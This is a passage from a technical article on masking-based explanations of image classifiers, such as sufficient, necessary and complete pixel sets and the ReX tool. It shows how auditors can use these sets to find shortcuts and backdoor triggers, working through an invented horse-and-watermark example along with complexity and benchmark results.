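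The meanings of "sufficient" and "necessary" also vary between papers. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) formalise both as ways to quantify how features contribute to a prediction. Their results don't necessarily apply to sets that simply pass or fail a masking test.

### The link to logic-based explanations

The logic-based counterpart of a sufficient set is an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the classifier's answer whatever values the other features take.

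*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both kinds of explanation with a classifier that turns marks out of 10 into a grade. It computes 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and uses the mark for an optional project instead if that is higher. A score of 9 or more earns an A. One student has 10 for both the quiz and the exam, 5 for the homework and no project, and gets an A.

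The quiz and the exam together give 3 + 6 = 9 points, which guarantees the A whatever the other marks are. This pair is the only abductive explanation. The quiz alone is a contrastive explanation, since reducing it to 0 lowers the score to 6.5, a C. The exam alone is another, since reducing it to 0 lowers the score to 3.5, an E.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, which means that it includes at least one feature from each of them and no unnecessary features. Likewise, every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive explanations. If an abductive explanation shared no features with some contrastive explanation, we could get a different answer by changing the contrastive features while keeping the abductive ones fixed, so the abductive features would not guarantee the answer. In the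 grades example, {quiz, exam} is the smallest set that includes a feature from both {quiz} and {exam}.

Kelly and Chockler show that multi-context sufficient sets are equivalent to abductive explanations when K contains all possible contexts. In the ladybird example, the shell and head together are the abductive explanation, and they include at least one region from each of the two necessary sets. The features here are switches that show or hide regions, and every hidden region has the same masking value. To guarantee the label whatever picture appeared in the hidden regions, K would also have to contain every such picture.

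According to another lemma in their paper, contrastive explanations are equivalent to single-context sufficient sets "in the same setting". This is true for the fully masked image if its label differs from the original label, and it matches the result about actual causes that Chockler and colleagues prove for that context.

The lemma does not generally hold for the original photograph, whose contrastive sets are its necessary sets. In the ladybird example, the shell is the only sufficient set, but the shell and the head are each necessary sets. Kelly and Chockler's proof also starts from visible pixels and the original label, which describes the unmasked photograph, not the masked one. An auditor who applied the lemma out of context could wrongly conclude that hiding a sufficient set must change the label.

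All the masking-based sets depend only on the classifier's outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every masked image have the same sets, even if they compute those outputs differently. Kelly and Chockler contrast this with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to produce heat maps. The heat maps can differ between two networks that are equivalent except for a constant shift in their inputs. The sets stay the same in that case, as long as the auditor shifts the masking value too.

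### How hard the sets are to find

Proving that a single-context sufficient set is minimal is the hard part of the decision problem and makes it co-NP-complete. Kelly and Chockler extend this result to necessary and complete sets. For necessary sets, they reverse all the switches and the output, so that hiding pixels from the whole image becomes the same problem as revealing them on a blank one. An appendix to an earlier version placed the problem in DP, a class that also allows for a hard search for an example. The co-NP result fits the definition better, because checking whether hiding the set changes the label takes only one query.

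They also claim co-NP-completeness for multi-context sufficient sets, but this claim needs a restriction. Their proof assumes that we can quickly check whether a smaller set works in every context. We can do this if K is a list of contexts to go through one by one. If K contains all possible maskings, the number of contexts doubles with every additional pixel, and the check is itself a hard problem.

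A result about random forests, which classify by majority vote among many decision trees, supports this restriction. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) proved that recognising an abductive explanation of a random forest is DP-complete. Random forests run quickly and the proof uses only yes-or-no features, so these forests fit the depth-2 model. Abductive explanations are also multi-context sufficient sets over all contexts. The general problem therefore can't be in co-NP unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

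Monotonic classifiers are much easier. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one abductive explanation by going through the features once and running the classifier twice for each. It needs to know that the classifier is monotonic, but otherwise requires only black-box access. For pixel switches, a simplified version needs one query per pixel:

1. Start with the whole image and hide one pixel.
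2. If the label stays the same, leave the pixel hidden. If it changes, reveal the pixel again.
3. Continue until every pixel has had its turn. The visible pixels are a sufficient set.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 queries. If the classifier isn't monotonic, the same procedure still returns pixels that produce the label, but the set may not be minimal. In the ladybird example, suppose we hide the head first. The label changes to "newt", so we put the head back. We then have to keep the shell as well and can hide only the leaf, so we end with the shell and head, although the shell alone would have been enough. If we had hidden the leaf first, we could have hidden the head next and ended with only the shell.

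*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reviews exact methods and reports that finding one abductive explanation is tractable for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers, among others. For random forests the problem is hard in theory, but existing methods usually solve it efficiently in practice. For some other families of classifiers, existing methods don't scale to large models. Kelly and Chockler argue that computing logic-based explanations depends on strict assumptions that image classifiers don't satisfy, and they offer causal explanations as an alternative. Exact causal explanations are also intractable, so Kelly and Chockler compute approximate ones.

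ReX ranks the pixels by approximate responsibility and adds them until the set passes the required tests, but nobody has shown that the resulting set is minimal. The corresponding result in logic-based work is called a weak abductive explanation. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses this term for a set that guarantees the answer, and drops the word "weak" only if the set is also minimal.

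### Sizes measured on three models

Kelly and Chockler computed the sets for three publicly available networks, ResNet50, MobileNet and the small vision transformer Swin_t. They used about 4,000 ImageNet pictures, the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection, and ECSSD, a collection of pictures with complex scenes. They set the masking value to 0 throughout. On a powerful graphics processor, computing all the sets for one picture took about 6 seconds with ResNet50 or MobileNet and about 16 seconds with Swin_t.

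MobileNet generally needed more pixels for a sufficient set than the other two networks, but few adjustment pixels afterwards. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.5 made the initial sets smaller and the sets of adjustment pixels larger, because more of the original confidence was still missing.

The researchers also recorded the label that each network gave after the necessary pixels were removed, and measured its distance from the original label in ImageNet's tree of categories, where the maximum is 24 steps. Most distances were fairly short, and the pattern was similar for all three networks. A few were very short, such as the change from "colobus" to "guenon". One of the longest came from the photograph that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox", which became "moped". Short distances suggest that the necessary pixels often hold details that separate similar classes. If removing a necessary set changed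 the label from a horse to a car, an auditor would have more reason to examine that set closely, although the "ox" photograph shows that an ordinary mistake can also produce a large change.

The sufficient sets that ReX found covered about 4% of the image on average, while the 1-complete sets covered about 53%. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is roughly 2,000 pixels compared with 26,600.

Part of this gap arises because the confidence is more sensitive than the label to the rest of the image. A set preserves the label as long as it puts one class ahead of the others, but it preserves the confidence only if it reproduces the balance between that class and all the others. Many parts of an image can shift this balance slightly without changing which class comes first. Kelly and Chockler required the confidence to match to four decimal places, so even a very small contribution from the background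 could make a set fail.

The search method probably widens the gap. It adds adjustment pixels in order of responsibility, lowest first, and stops when the confidence matches. This doesn't guarantee a minimal set, so the average for minimal 1-complete sets could be well below 53%. A looser tolerance would presumably reduce the average further.

The classifier can recognise the object from the 4% alone, so it doesn't need the full 53%. The other 96% of the pixels can still affect its confidence, and some of them may be enough for the same label on their own.

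## A worked example with a trigger, a watermark and a horse

Suppose a picture has four regions: an animal's head (a), its body (b), a small patch in the corner (t) and some grass (g). With all four visible, a classifier labels the picture "horse". The picture is invented, and so are the four classifiers in this table, each of which follows a simple rule:

| Rule | The classifier answers "horse" when | Animal in the picture |
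|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | t is visible | dog |
| 2. Either-or | t is visible, or a and b both are | horse |
| 3. Both-needed | t and a are both visible | horse |
| 4. Grass | t is visible and g is not, or a and b are both visible | horse |

The auditor always hides or reveals a whole region. That leaves only 16 possible maskings, so we can find every minimal set by hand. None of the four classifiers labels the blank picture "horse", so the empty set is never an explanation.

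| Rule | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | {t} | {t} | {t} |
| 2. Either-or | {t}, {a, b} | {t, a}, {t, b} | {t, a}, {t, b} |
| 3. Both-needed | {t, a} | {t}, {a} | {t, a} |
| 4. Grass | {t}, {a, b} | {a}, {b} | {a, b}, {t, a}, {t, b} |

### A trigger on a dog

The trigger rule is the easy case. The classifier labels the patch on a blank picture "horse" and the picture without the patch "dog". These two queries show that {t} is sufficient, necessary and complete.

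The auditor should also record the label the classifier gives when the patch is hidden, since O doesn't include it. Here the new label is correct, which suggests that the classifier can recognise a dog and that the patch was overriding that ability.

### A watermark that the horse makes redundant

In the either-or example, the patch is a watermark on a photograph of a real horse, and the classifier has learned to recognise both the watermark and the horse. The label changes only when we hide the watermark together with part of the horse.

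An auditor who only removed suspicious patches would miss this shortcut. Revealing the watermark alone exposes it with one query.

The complete sets are less helpful because each adds part of the horse to the watermark. The set {t, a}, for example, shows the watermark next to the horse's head, so an auditor might assume that the head caused the classification. The same set is also complete under the both-needed rule, so it doesn't show whether the watermark can produce the label without the head.

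We could have worked out the necessary sets here from the hitting-set theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues, without hiding anything. Each set has to include t, to hit {t}, and either a or b, to hit {a, b}.

Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the real watermark from one PASCAL horse photograph and found that it was not redundant in that image. But the Fisher vector model could also recognise a horse with its rider, so some other watermarked photographs plausibly followed the either-or rule. Removing only the watermark from one of those would not have changed the model's prediction.

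### A watermark that needs the head

Under the both-needed rule, the classifier gives the label "horse" only when the watermark and the horse's head are both visible. The watermark alone on a blank picture doesn't produce that label, so this time the reveal test misses the dependence on the watermark and the removal test detects it.

Attackers can plant rules of this kind. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) describes a backdoor whose trigger is meant to work only on pictures from one source class. When the trigger was added, the infected model gave the target label to nearly all pictures from that class but to only about one in eight from other classes. In the example, a would be the features of the source class. An auditor who tested the trigger on a blank background or on pictures of the wrong class could easily conclude that it was harmless.

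A backdoor with a conjunction can work without a patch. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) discusses an attack on a face recognition model in which the trigger is two particular people appearing in the same picture, so nothing in the picture looks out of place. If the attack works only when both faces are present, each face is a necessary set and only the pair is sufficient.

### A patch that grass switches off

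The grass rule is non-monotonic, like the real classifier that confused a ladybird with a newt. The patch alone on a blank picture gets the label "horse". Revealing the grass removes the label, which returns only when the head and body are both visible.

In the full picture the grass is visible, so the patch has no effect on the label. The label depends on the head and the body, and hiding either one changes it. So {t} is a sufficient set and {a} is a necessary set, but they have no region in common. This can happen only because the rule is non-monotonic.

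Hiding more of the image can also bring the label back. If we hide the head, "horse" disappears. If we then hide the grass too, "horse" returns, because the grass no longer cancels the patch's effect.

The quick method for finding necessary sets fails here. Taking one region from each of {t} and {a, b} would give {t, a} and {t, b}, as under the either-or rule, but the necessary sets are {a} and {b}. The theorem applies only to sets that guarantee the label however the other regions are masked, and {a, b} is the only minimal one. The patch does not guarantee the label because it fails to produce it when the grass is visible and part of the horse is hidden.

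Whether the patch is a shortcut depends on whether the auditor is asking about this photograph or about how the classifier treats other images. The patch doesn't affect this photograph's label, but the same classifier would label a dog "horse" if somebody photographed the dog indoors and put the patch in the corner.

### Responsibility in the four cases

Chockler and colleagues define the responsibility of a pixel as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no sufficient set does. Counting regions instead of pixels gives these values:

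| Rule | t | a | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Either-or | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Both-needed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Grass | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The patch has the highest value, alone or tied, under every rule. This helps somebody searching for small patches, because a region that can produce the label alone always ranks first. However, a responsibility of 1 doesn't mean that the label of the full picture depends on the region. The either-or and grass rules give identical values, although the patch doesn't affect the full picture's label under the grass rule. The grass gets 0 under that rule, even though it stops the patch from working.

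*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* defines responsibility differently, as 1/(1 + |Γ|). For each region in our example, Γ is the smallest set of other regions that we can hide without changing the label, such that hiding this region as well changes it.

Under the either-or rule, t, a and b all get 1/2. The watermark matters only after we hide the head or the body, and the head and body each matter only after we hide the watermark. Under the grass rule, a and b get 1, because hiding either one alone changes the label. The patch gets 1/3, because it matters only after we hide the grass and part of the horse.

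This second measure distinguishes the two rules, but it ranks a redundant watermark no higher than the horse's head. An auditor who wants to find shortcuts has good reason to prefer the first measure and then test separately whether the patch is needed.

### Which results point to a trigger or a shortcut

Suppose an auditor suspects a patch and queries the classifier twice, once with the patch alone on a blank picture and once with only the patch hidden.

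| Patch alone | Patch hidden | What this suggests about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "horse" | label changes | The patch produces the label and the picture needs it, as with the trigger on the dog. |
| "horse" | still "horse" | The patch can produce the label, but the rest of the picture can too. |
| another label | label changes | The label needs the patch, but the patch needs other regions. |
| another label | still "horse" | The patch has no effect in either test. |

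The second row covers both the either-or rule and the grass rule. One more query, with only the patch and the grass visible, separates them, because the either-or classifier outputs "horse" and the grass classifier doesn't. In a real picture, the auditor wouldn't know in advance which region might cancel the patch, so separating the rules could take many queries.

The last row doesn't rule out that the patch contributes to the label. Suppose a fifth classifier outputs "horse" when t and a are both visible, or when b and g both are. The patch alone doesn't produce the label, and hiding it doesn't change the label because the body and the grass are enough. But {t, a} is a sufficient set, so a watermark together with a head would produce the label.

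A result is most suspicious when a small patch alone produces a wrong label and hiding the patch restores the correct one. We would expect this from a trigger that overrides every class. In a correctly labelled image of a horse, a watermark that is enough to produce the label without any part of the horse suggests a shortcut, even if hiding the watermark doesn't change the label. A watermark that produces the label only together with part of the horse suggests a weaker shortcut or a backdoor limited to some classes.

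These results still don't distinguish an accident from an attack. On a picture of a dog, the either-or rule reduces to the trigger rule, because there is no horse's head or body to recognise, only the patch. So a classifier with an accidental watermark shortcut can behave on a dog exactly as if it had a backdoor, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues' model did when they pasted the tag onto a sports car. An attacker's trigger on a real horse can also look like a redundant watermark. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs evidence from outside the picture, such as whether the patch is common in photographs of horses.

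To call a feature a shortcut, we also have to compare it with the correct label, which the classifier's answers can't give us. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also sorts text features by necessity and sufficiency, but with respect to the correct label. For example, the word "not" can be necessary for one sentence to contradict another without being sufficient. In our four-region tests, we look only at the label the classifier gives. A watermark is suspicious because it is enough to make the classifier answer "horse" but has nothing to do with whether the animal is a horse.

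*UNMASK* (2026) screens suspected cues in text classifiers. It takes examples that contain a cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's associated label more often on these than on examples without the cue. The equivalent test for the redundant watermark would use watermarked pictures of dogs, which contain no horse to hide the watermark's effect.

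### When the small region is legitimate

If we replace the patch in the trigger rule with a zebra's stripes and the label with "zebra", the sets are the same. A small region can therefore be sufficient, necessary and complete without being a backdoor trigger. It may be the feature that distinguishes one class from another, like the muzzle in the colobus picture that Kelly and Chockler analysed.

Such features can even act as triggers when someone moves them to another picture. Liu and colleagues show a 25-by-25-pixel patch with the eyes, beak and other features of a junco, a small bird. Stamping this patch in the corner of hummingbird pictures made an ImageNet model with no planted backdoor misclassify 78% of them. They argue that such patches are inevitable when two classes are similar, and that neither the model nor its makers are at fault.

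They also examined models from TrojAI, a competition in which teams try to tell backdoored models from clean ones. One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. Two well-known backdoor scanners flagged this model as backdoored because a small patch resembling the symbol was enough to change its prediction from one class to the other. Up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round of the competition had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

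*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a very small natural patch trigger, similar in form to an injected one, in a model trained normally on clean data. If a patch like this appeared in a picture, it could produce the same sets as a planted trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the training.

*EX-RAY* tries to separate the two cases by comparing the features in a trigger with the features that distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but also increased the scanner's miss rate for backdoored models by up to 30%. The method compares internal activations, so an auditor with black-box access can't use it. The auditor can still make the comparison by eye, since a person can easily see that a beak belongs to a bird and a copyright tag doesn't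 belong to a horse.

Some sufficient sets don't form a recognisable object. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) shows small sets of pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, that models classified with at least 99% confidence. In the paper's terms, a model "overinterprets" an image when it relies on signals that carry over to test pictures but have no meaning to people. To check whether the signals carry over, the researchers trained new classifiers on only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture. A scattered set like this might be a shortcut, but it gives an auditor no object to remove or paste elsewhere.

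The size of a sufficient set doesn't establish whether a model relies on a shortcut or trigger either. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX on 15 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the average sufficient set covered between 5% and 25% of the picture, depending on the model. A set covering 5% of the picture is therefore typical for some models but small for others.

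For all 15 models, the sufficient sets were larger on average when the label was wrong. A trigger should have the opposite effect, since it produces a wrong label from a small patch. A wrong label with an unusually small sufficient set may therefore be worth checking. But the averages for right and wrong labels were often close (5.2% and 6.5% for one model), so size could at most help an auditor decide which pictures to examine first.

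## Finding the sets by querying the model

With only four regions, an auditor can find every sufficient, necessary and complete set by checking 16 maskings. But if each pixel is treated as its own region, a picture with n pixels has 2^n maskings. At a billion queries per second, checking every masking of a 100-pixel picture would take about 40 trillion years. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the number of maskings has 15,105 digits.

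ReX avoids this by starting with large regions and looking more closely only at those that keep the label. Chockler and colleagues divide the algorithm into two independent parts. One ranks the pixels by approximate responsibility, and the other uses the ranking to build an approximate sufficient set. Both parts need only the top-1 label.

### Narrowing down the region

ReX first queries the classifier with the whole picture, to learn which label it has to preserve. It then proceeds as follows, with its default settings:

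1. Cut the picture into four rectangles at random.
2. Query the classifier with each combination of rectangles visible and everything else masked.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility, based on the combinations that kept the label.
4. Take the smallest combination that kept the label, cut its rectangles into four smaller ones, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on those.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels, or when all four rectangles have the same responsibility.
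6. Divide each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 until there are results from 20 random starting cuts. Add up the values for each pixel and rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
8. Start again from a fully masked picture and reveal pixels in ranked order until the original label returns. The revealed pixels are the approximate sufficient set.

Four rectangles give 15 combinations, excluding the blank picture. One is the whole picture, and ReX already has its label, so 14 queries are enough. Chockler and colleagues chose four partly because a graphics processor can usually handle 15 masked pictures in a single batch. They argue that more rectangles would add nothing, since repeated cutting eventually produces the same small pieces.

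Suppose a traffic sign image of 32 by 32 pixels has a 4 by 4 trigger in the lower right corner, and the classifier gives the attacker's label exactly when all 16 trigger pixels are visible. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every cut produces four equal squares. After the first cut, eight of the 15 combinations include the quarter with the trigger, and all eight keep the label. The smallest is that quarter alone, with 256 pixels. Two more cuts narrow this to 64 pixels and then to the 16 pixels of the trigger. A fourth cut splits the trigger into four pieces of four pixels each. The classifier now gives the label only if all four pieces are visible, so they have the same responsibility and the search stops after 56 queries.

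A random cut will often run through the trigger. The model may then output the label only when two rectangles are both visible, so ReX keeps one fully visible while it subdivides the other, then swaps them. The rectangle left whole gains no extra responsibility during this step.

Some cuts don't narrow the search. If the important pixels are in the middle of the picture, cutting it into quarters can give all four rectangles the same responsibility, and ReX has to start again from another cut. This is one reason it uses 20 starting cuts. Chockler and colleagues show how the map of responsibility changes over successive rounds, using a photograph of a bus partly hidden behind a person. After one round, the map was crude. After ten, it had two separate peaks, one on either side of the person. By round 100, the peak around the rear tyre was clearly dominant, and the other was fainter but still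 present.

### Which rule for responsibility?

Step 3 needs a rule for computing responsibility. The journal version of the paper describes the calculation in three places, and the descriptions don't agree:

- **The definition** is the one behind the values for the four invented classifiers, 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the region.
- **The pseudocode** uses 1/(k + 1). Here k is the smallest number of hidden regions in any picture that shows the region and keeps the label.
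- **The paragraph next to the pseudocode** adds a condition. It counts only those pictures that would lose the label if we hid the region as well.

The paper also states the values it expects in two cases. A region that is all the classifier needs has a responsibility of 1, and if the classifier needs two regions together, each has 0.5. We can apply each rule to these cases, assuming that the remaining regions have no effect:

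| Source of the values | One region is enough | Two regions are needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the paper | 1 | 0.5 each |
| Definition | 1, and 0 for the others | 0.5 each, and 0 for the others |
| Pseudocode | 1 for all four regions | 1 for all four regions |
| Paragraph next to it | 1, and 0 for the others | 1 each, and 0 for the others |

Only the definition gives both of the stated values. The pseudocode gives every region a responsibility of 1 in any picture, because the original picture keeps the label with nothing hidden, which makes k equal to 0. ReX would then stop after the first cut, since equal responsibility is one of its stopping conditions. Leaving the original picture out of the count would turn every 1 in the last two rows into 0.5. This would be correct for the two regions in the two-region case, but the one-region case would be wrong.

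The appendix also supports the definition by proving that it matches Halpern's general measure of responsibility, 1/(|X| + |W|), if the classifier gives the blank picture a different label. Here X is the cause and W is the set of variables held fixed. W is empty for independent pixels, so the measure reduces to 1/|X|. The definition is therefore the rule to use when interpreting ReX's results.

The choice affects shortcut detection because the paragraph's rule is equivalent to the 1/(1 + |Γ|) measure, which ranks a redundant watermark no higher than the horse's head.

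The released ReX software may work slightly differently again. According to its code reference, the responsibility function takes one masked picture at a time, and the tool updates its maps with every masked picture that kept the label. The version for brain scans described in *3D ReX* (2025) likewise starts from a map of zeros and accumulates responsibility from all such pictures. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) states that responsibility tends to concentrate on the pixels that occur most often in these pictures. This suggests that the software sums over many combinations, whereas the definition looks only for the smallest one. The code reference doesn't give the function's formula, so it doesn't confirm this. The difference should be minor for a small trigger that works alone, because the region with the trigger belongs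 to every combination that keeps the label and ranks first either way.

Exact responsibility takes too much computation for photographs, so nobody can directly check how close ReX's ranking comes to it. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) makes this check for classifiers that are logical formulas with yes-or-no inputs. A variant of ReX called b-rex came significantly closer to the exact values than the other tools did. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for a neural network with 50,000 input pixels, which is far more complex than a formula with a few inputs.

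### From the ranking to a set of pixels

ReX divides a rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels. If the responsibility is 1, each pixel gets 1/16 in a rectangle of 16 pixels but only 1/256 in a rectangle of 256. Pixels therefore rank higher when ReX isolates them in a small area. Chockler and colleagues describe the final values as averages over the starting cuts, but their pseudocode sums the values, which produces the same ranking.

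In the pseudocode, ReX reveals one pixel at a time and queries the classifier after each. According to ReX's *Configuration* page, the tool reveals ten at a time by default, which saves queries but can include up to nine extra pixels. For the traffic sign's 16-pixel trigger, even a perfect ranking would produce a set of 20 pixels.

The result always keeps the label but may not be minimal. Chockler and colleagues say their sets are very close to minimal on real images, citing their small size. But a small set can contain pixels that aren't needed to keep the label. If a picture has two separate cues, for example, the top of the ranking may mix pixels from both, so ReX will reveal some of the second cue before it has revealed all of the first.

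An auditor can then shrink the resulting set with the pixel-by-pixel procedure for monotonic classifiers, which takes 20 queries for a set of 20 pixels. The smaller set may still not be minimal if the classifier isn't monotonic.

The *Configuration* page notes that the classifier's confidence in very small sets is often very low, and that a set which keeps the label when the classifier processes 64 pictures in a batch can sometimes fail when it processes the same picture alone. This happens because rounding error can change which class scores highest when two are almost tied. To make the result repeatable, an auditor can set a minimum confidence, so that ReX keeps adding pixels until the set reaches it. The auditor can also fix the random seed, since the starting cuts are random and two runs can otherwise return different sets.

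### How many queries this takes

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of queries is O(2^s nN), where s is the number of rectangles in each cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting cuts. The O means that the number of queries grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and the default settings, the expression is

2^4 × 50,176 × 20 = 16,056,320.

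Sixteen million queries is the worst case, in which ReX has to cut up the whole picture almost down to single pixels. Usually it discards most of the picture early on. If every cut produces equal parts and one part always keeps the label, seven cuts take ReX from 50,176 pixels to parts of about three. That takes 98 queries for each starting cut, or 1,960 for all 20. A sufficient set covering 3.3% of the picture has about 1,660 pixels, so revealing them ten at a time takes another 166 queries, for a total of a little over 2,100. The actual number will vary because real cuts are uneven and keeping the label sometimes takes several rectangles, but it should be much closer to two thousand than to sixteen million.

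The bound no longer has n as an exponent. Doubling the number of pixels at most roughly doubles the number of queries, whereas in an exhaustive search it would square that number.

The bound holds only if ReX doesn't refine the same pixels repeatedly. Read literally, the pseudocode refines every combination that keeps the label, and these combinations overlap. In the traffic sign example, eight combinations contained the trigger, and refining all eight separately at every level would quickly exceed the bound. By default, ReX avoids this by refining only the smallest. It also has an option to keep all combinations, which may slow it down significantly, according to the documentation.

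### Necessary and complete sets from the same ranking

ReX finds necessary and complete sets without a second search. Kelly and Chockler use the ranking to edit two pictures at once, one that starts blank and one that starts as the original. At each step, they copy the next pixel in the ranking into the first picture and mask the same pixel in the second, so each picture always shows exactly the pixels that the other hides.

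The pixels copied so far are sufficient once the model gives the first picture the original label. They meet the condition for a necessary set, though the set may not be minimal, once the model no longer gives the second picture that label. Kelly and Chockler's search for a complete set stops when both conditions hold. If the auditor has set a confidence threshold δ, the model's confidence on the first picture must also meet it.

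We can try this on the four invented classifiers, with regions in place of pixels:

| Rule | Ranking | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | t | {t} | {t} | {t} |
| Either-or | t, then a and b | {t} | {t, a} | {t, a} |
| Both-needed | t and a | {t, a} | {t} | {t, a} |
| Grass | t, then a and b | {t} | {t, a} | {t, a} |

The table takes tied regions in alphabetical order, except that t comes first. Each set in the table is correct except the necessary set for the grass rule, which should be {a} or {b}. The patch ranks first, so the method hides it first and then has to include it in the set. If an approximate necessary set includes a suspicious patch, the auditor should therefore hide the patch alone before concluding that it is necessary for the label.

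The method also finds only one set of each kind. For the either-or rule, it finds {t, a} but misses {t, b}.

Kelly and Chockler describe their result as an approximation to a multi-context complete set, which keeps the label however we mask the rest of the picture. But the algorithm tests only two pictures at each step, so it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same under the other maskings. For example, the patch and the head, which form the complete set for the grass rule, keep the label on a blank background, but not if the grass is visible and the horse's body is hidden.

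In a final stage, ReX adds the adjustment pixels, choosing ones with low responsibility if the confidence is too high and ones with higher responsibility if the confidence is too low.

In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. Its confidence was only 0.04 on the sufficient set, which was very small, and 0.757 on the complete set, higher than on the whole photograph. Hiding the complete set changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, ReX had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the photograph. The added pixels lowered the confidence in "washbasin" even though ResNet50 also labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone.

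### How ReX compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other explanation tools on three networks: ResNet50, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNext-Large. They used four datasets of ordinary photographs, one of which had black rectangles added to the images.

Besides LIME and RISE, the tools included Grad-CAM, a white-box tool that passes gradient information back to the network's last convolutional layer and highlights the areas that were active there. SHAP is a family of methods based on Shapley values, a game theory concept for dividing credit among team members. KernelShap estimates these values by altering the picture, much as LIME does, while GradientShap needs the gradient.

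The other tools produce heat maps rather than minimal sufficient sets. To make the results comparable, Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's extraction step to every tool's heat map. They ranked the pixels by the heat map and revealed them in that order until the classifier gave the original label again. The area is the share of the image revealed at that point.

They also measured insertion curves, which show how the model's confidence in the label rises as pixels are added in ranked order. If the ranking puts the most useful pixels first, the confidence rises early and the area under the curve is large. They divided the confidence by its value for the whole picture, so the result can exceed 1 when part of a picture scores higher than the whole.

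These are the averages for ImageNet pictures:

| Tool | Area, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Area, ViT | Insertion, ViT | Area, ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 | 6.2% |
| GradientShap | 28.6% | 0.65 | 38.7% | 0.56 | 13.9% |
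| KernelShap | 66.9% | 0.25 | 54.8% | 0.35 | 43.6% |

ReX had the smallest average area for all three networks on all four collections. Its results also varied less. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the standard deviation of the area was 3.5 percentage points for ReX, 8.4 for Grad-CAM and 9.7 for LIME.

The insertion curves only partly support the conclusion by Chockler and colleagues that ReX outperforms the other tools on this measure. ReX did so on all four collections with ResNet50, but LIME had a higher value than ReX on all of them with the vision transformer.

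Using the same extraction step for every tool holds them all to the same standard, but it tests the other tools on a task that only ReX was designed for. ReX ranks pixels by whether they keep the label when the rest of the picture is masked, and the extraction step measures almost exactly that. The comparison therefore shows that ReX's ranking is good for finding small sufficient sets, not that the other heat maps are worse for other purposes. All tools also ran with their default settings, which may have suited some badly. Grad-CAM was built around convolutional layers, so its result on the vision transformer, a different kind of network, probably reflects that mismatch more than the method's general quality.

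Kelly and Chockler also used the rankings from Grad-CAM and LIME to search for sets. Across three networks, LIME's sufficient sets covered about 14% of the picture, compared with about 4% for ReX. Grad-CAM's sufficient sets were almost as small as ReX's on ResNet50, averaging 2,561 pixels, but they averaged 30,465 pixels on the small vision transformer Swin_t. The 1-complete sets were similar in size for all three tools, at 53% of the picture for ReX, 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM. An auditor can therefore use the same procedure with another tool's ranking, and one with access to a ResNet50's internals would lose little by using Grad-CAM.

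ReX took about 4 seconds to produce its ranking and about 6 seconds including the extraction. Grad-CAM produced its heat map almost instantly and took about 4 seconds including the extraction. The heat map alone took LIME about 4 seconds and RISE about 10. These times are for a server with a powerful graphics processor. For a commercial system that the auditor can reach only over the internet, the number of queries would matter more than the computing time, especially if each query costs money.

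Chockler and colleagues also measured how much of each sufficient set lay within a hand-drawn outline of the object. For ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC 2012, the average was 64% for ReX and no more than 33% for any other tool. On the ECSSD collection, Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%) did slightly better than ReX (62%). A tool scores well on this measure by pointing to the object, so the measure is a poor guide for finding shortcuts. If a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, a tool that correctly returned the tag would score zero.

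LIME and ReX divide the image differently, which could matter for small patches. LIME groups pixels of similar colour or texture into segments and never refines them, so a faint watermark may end up in the same segment as a large piece of background. ReX cuts the image at random and keeps cutting, so it doesn't depend on the watermark having visible edges.

### Where the search could miss a trigger

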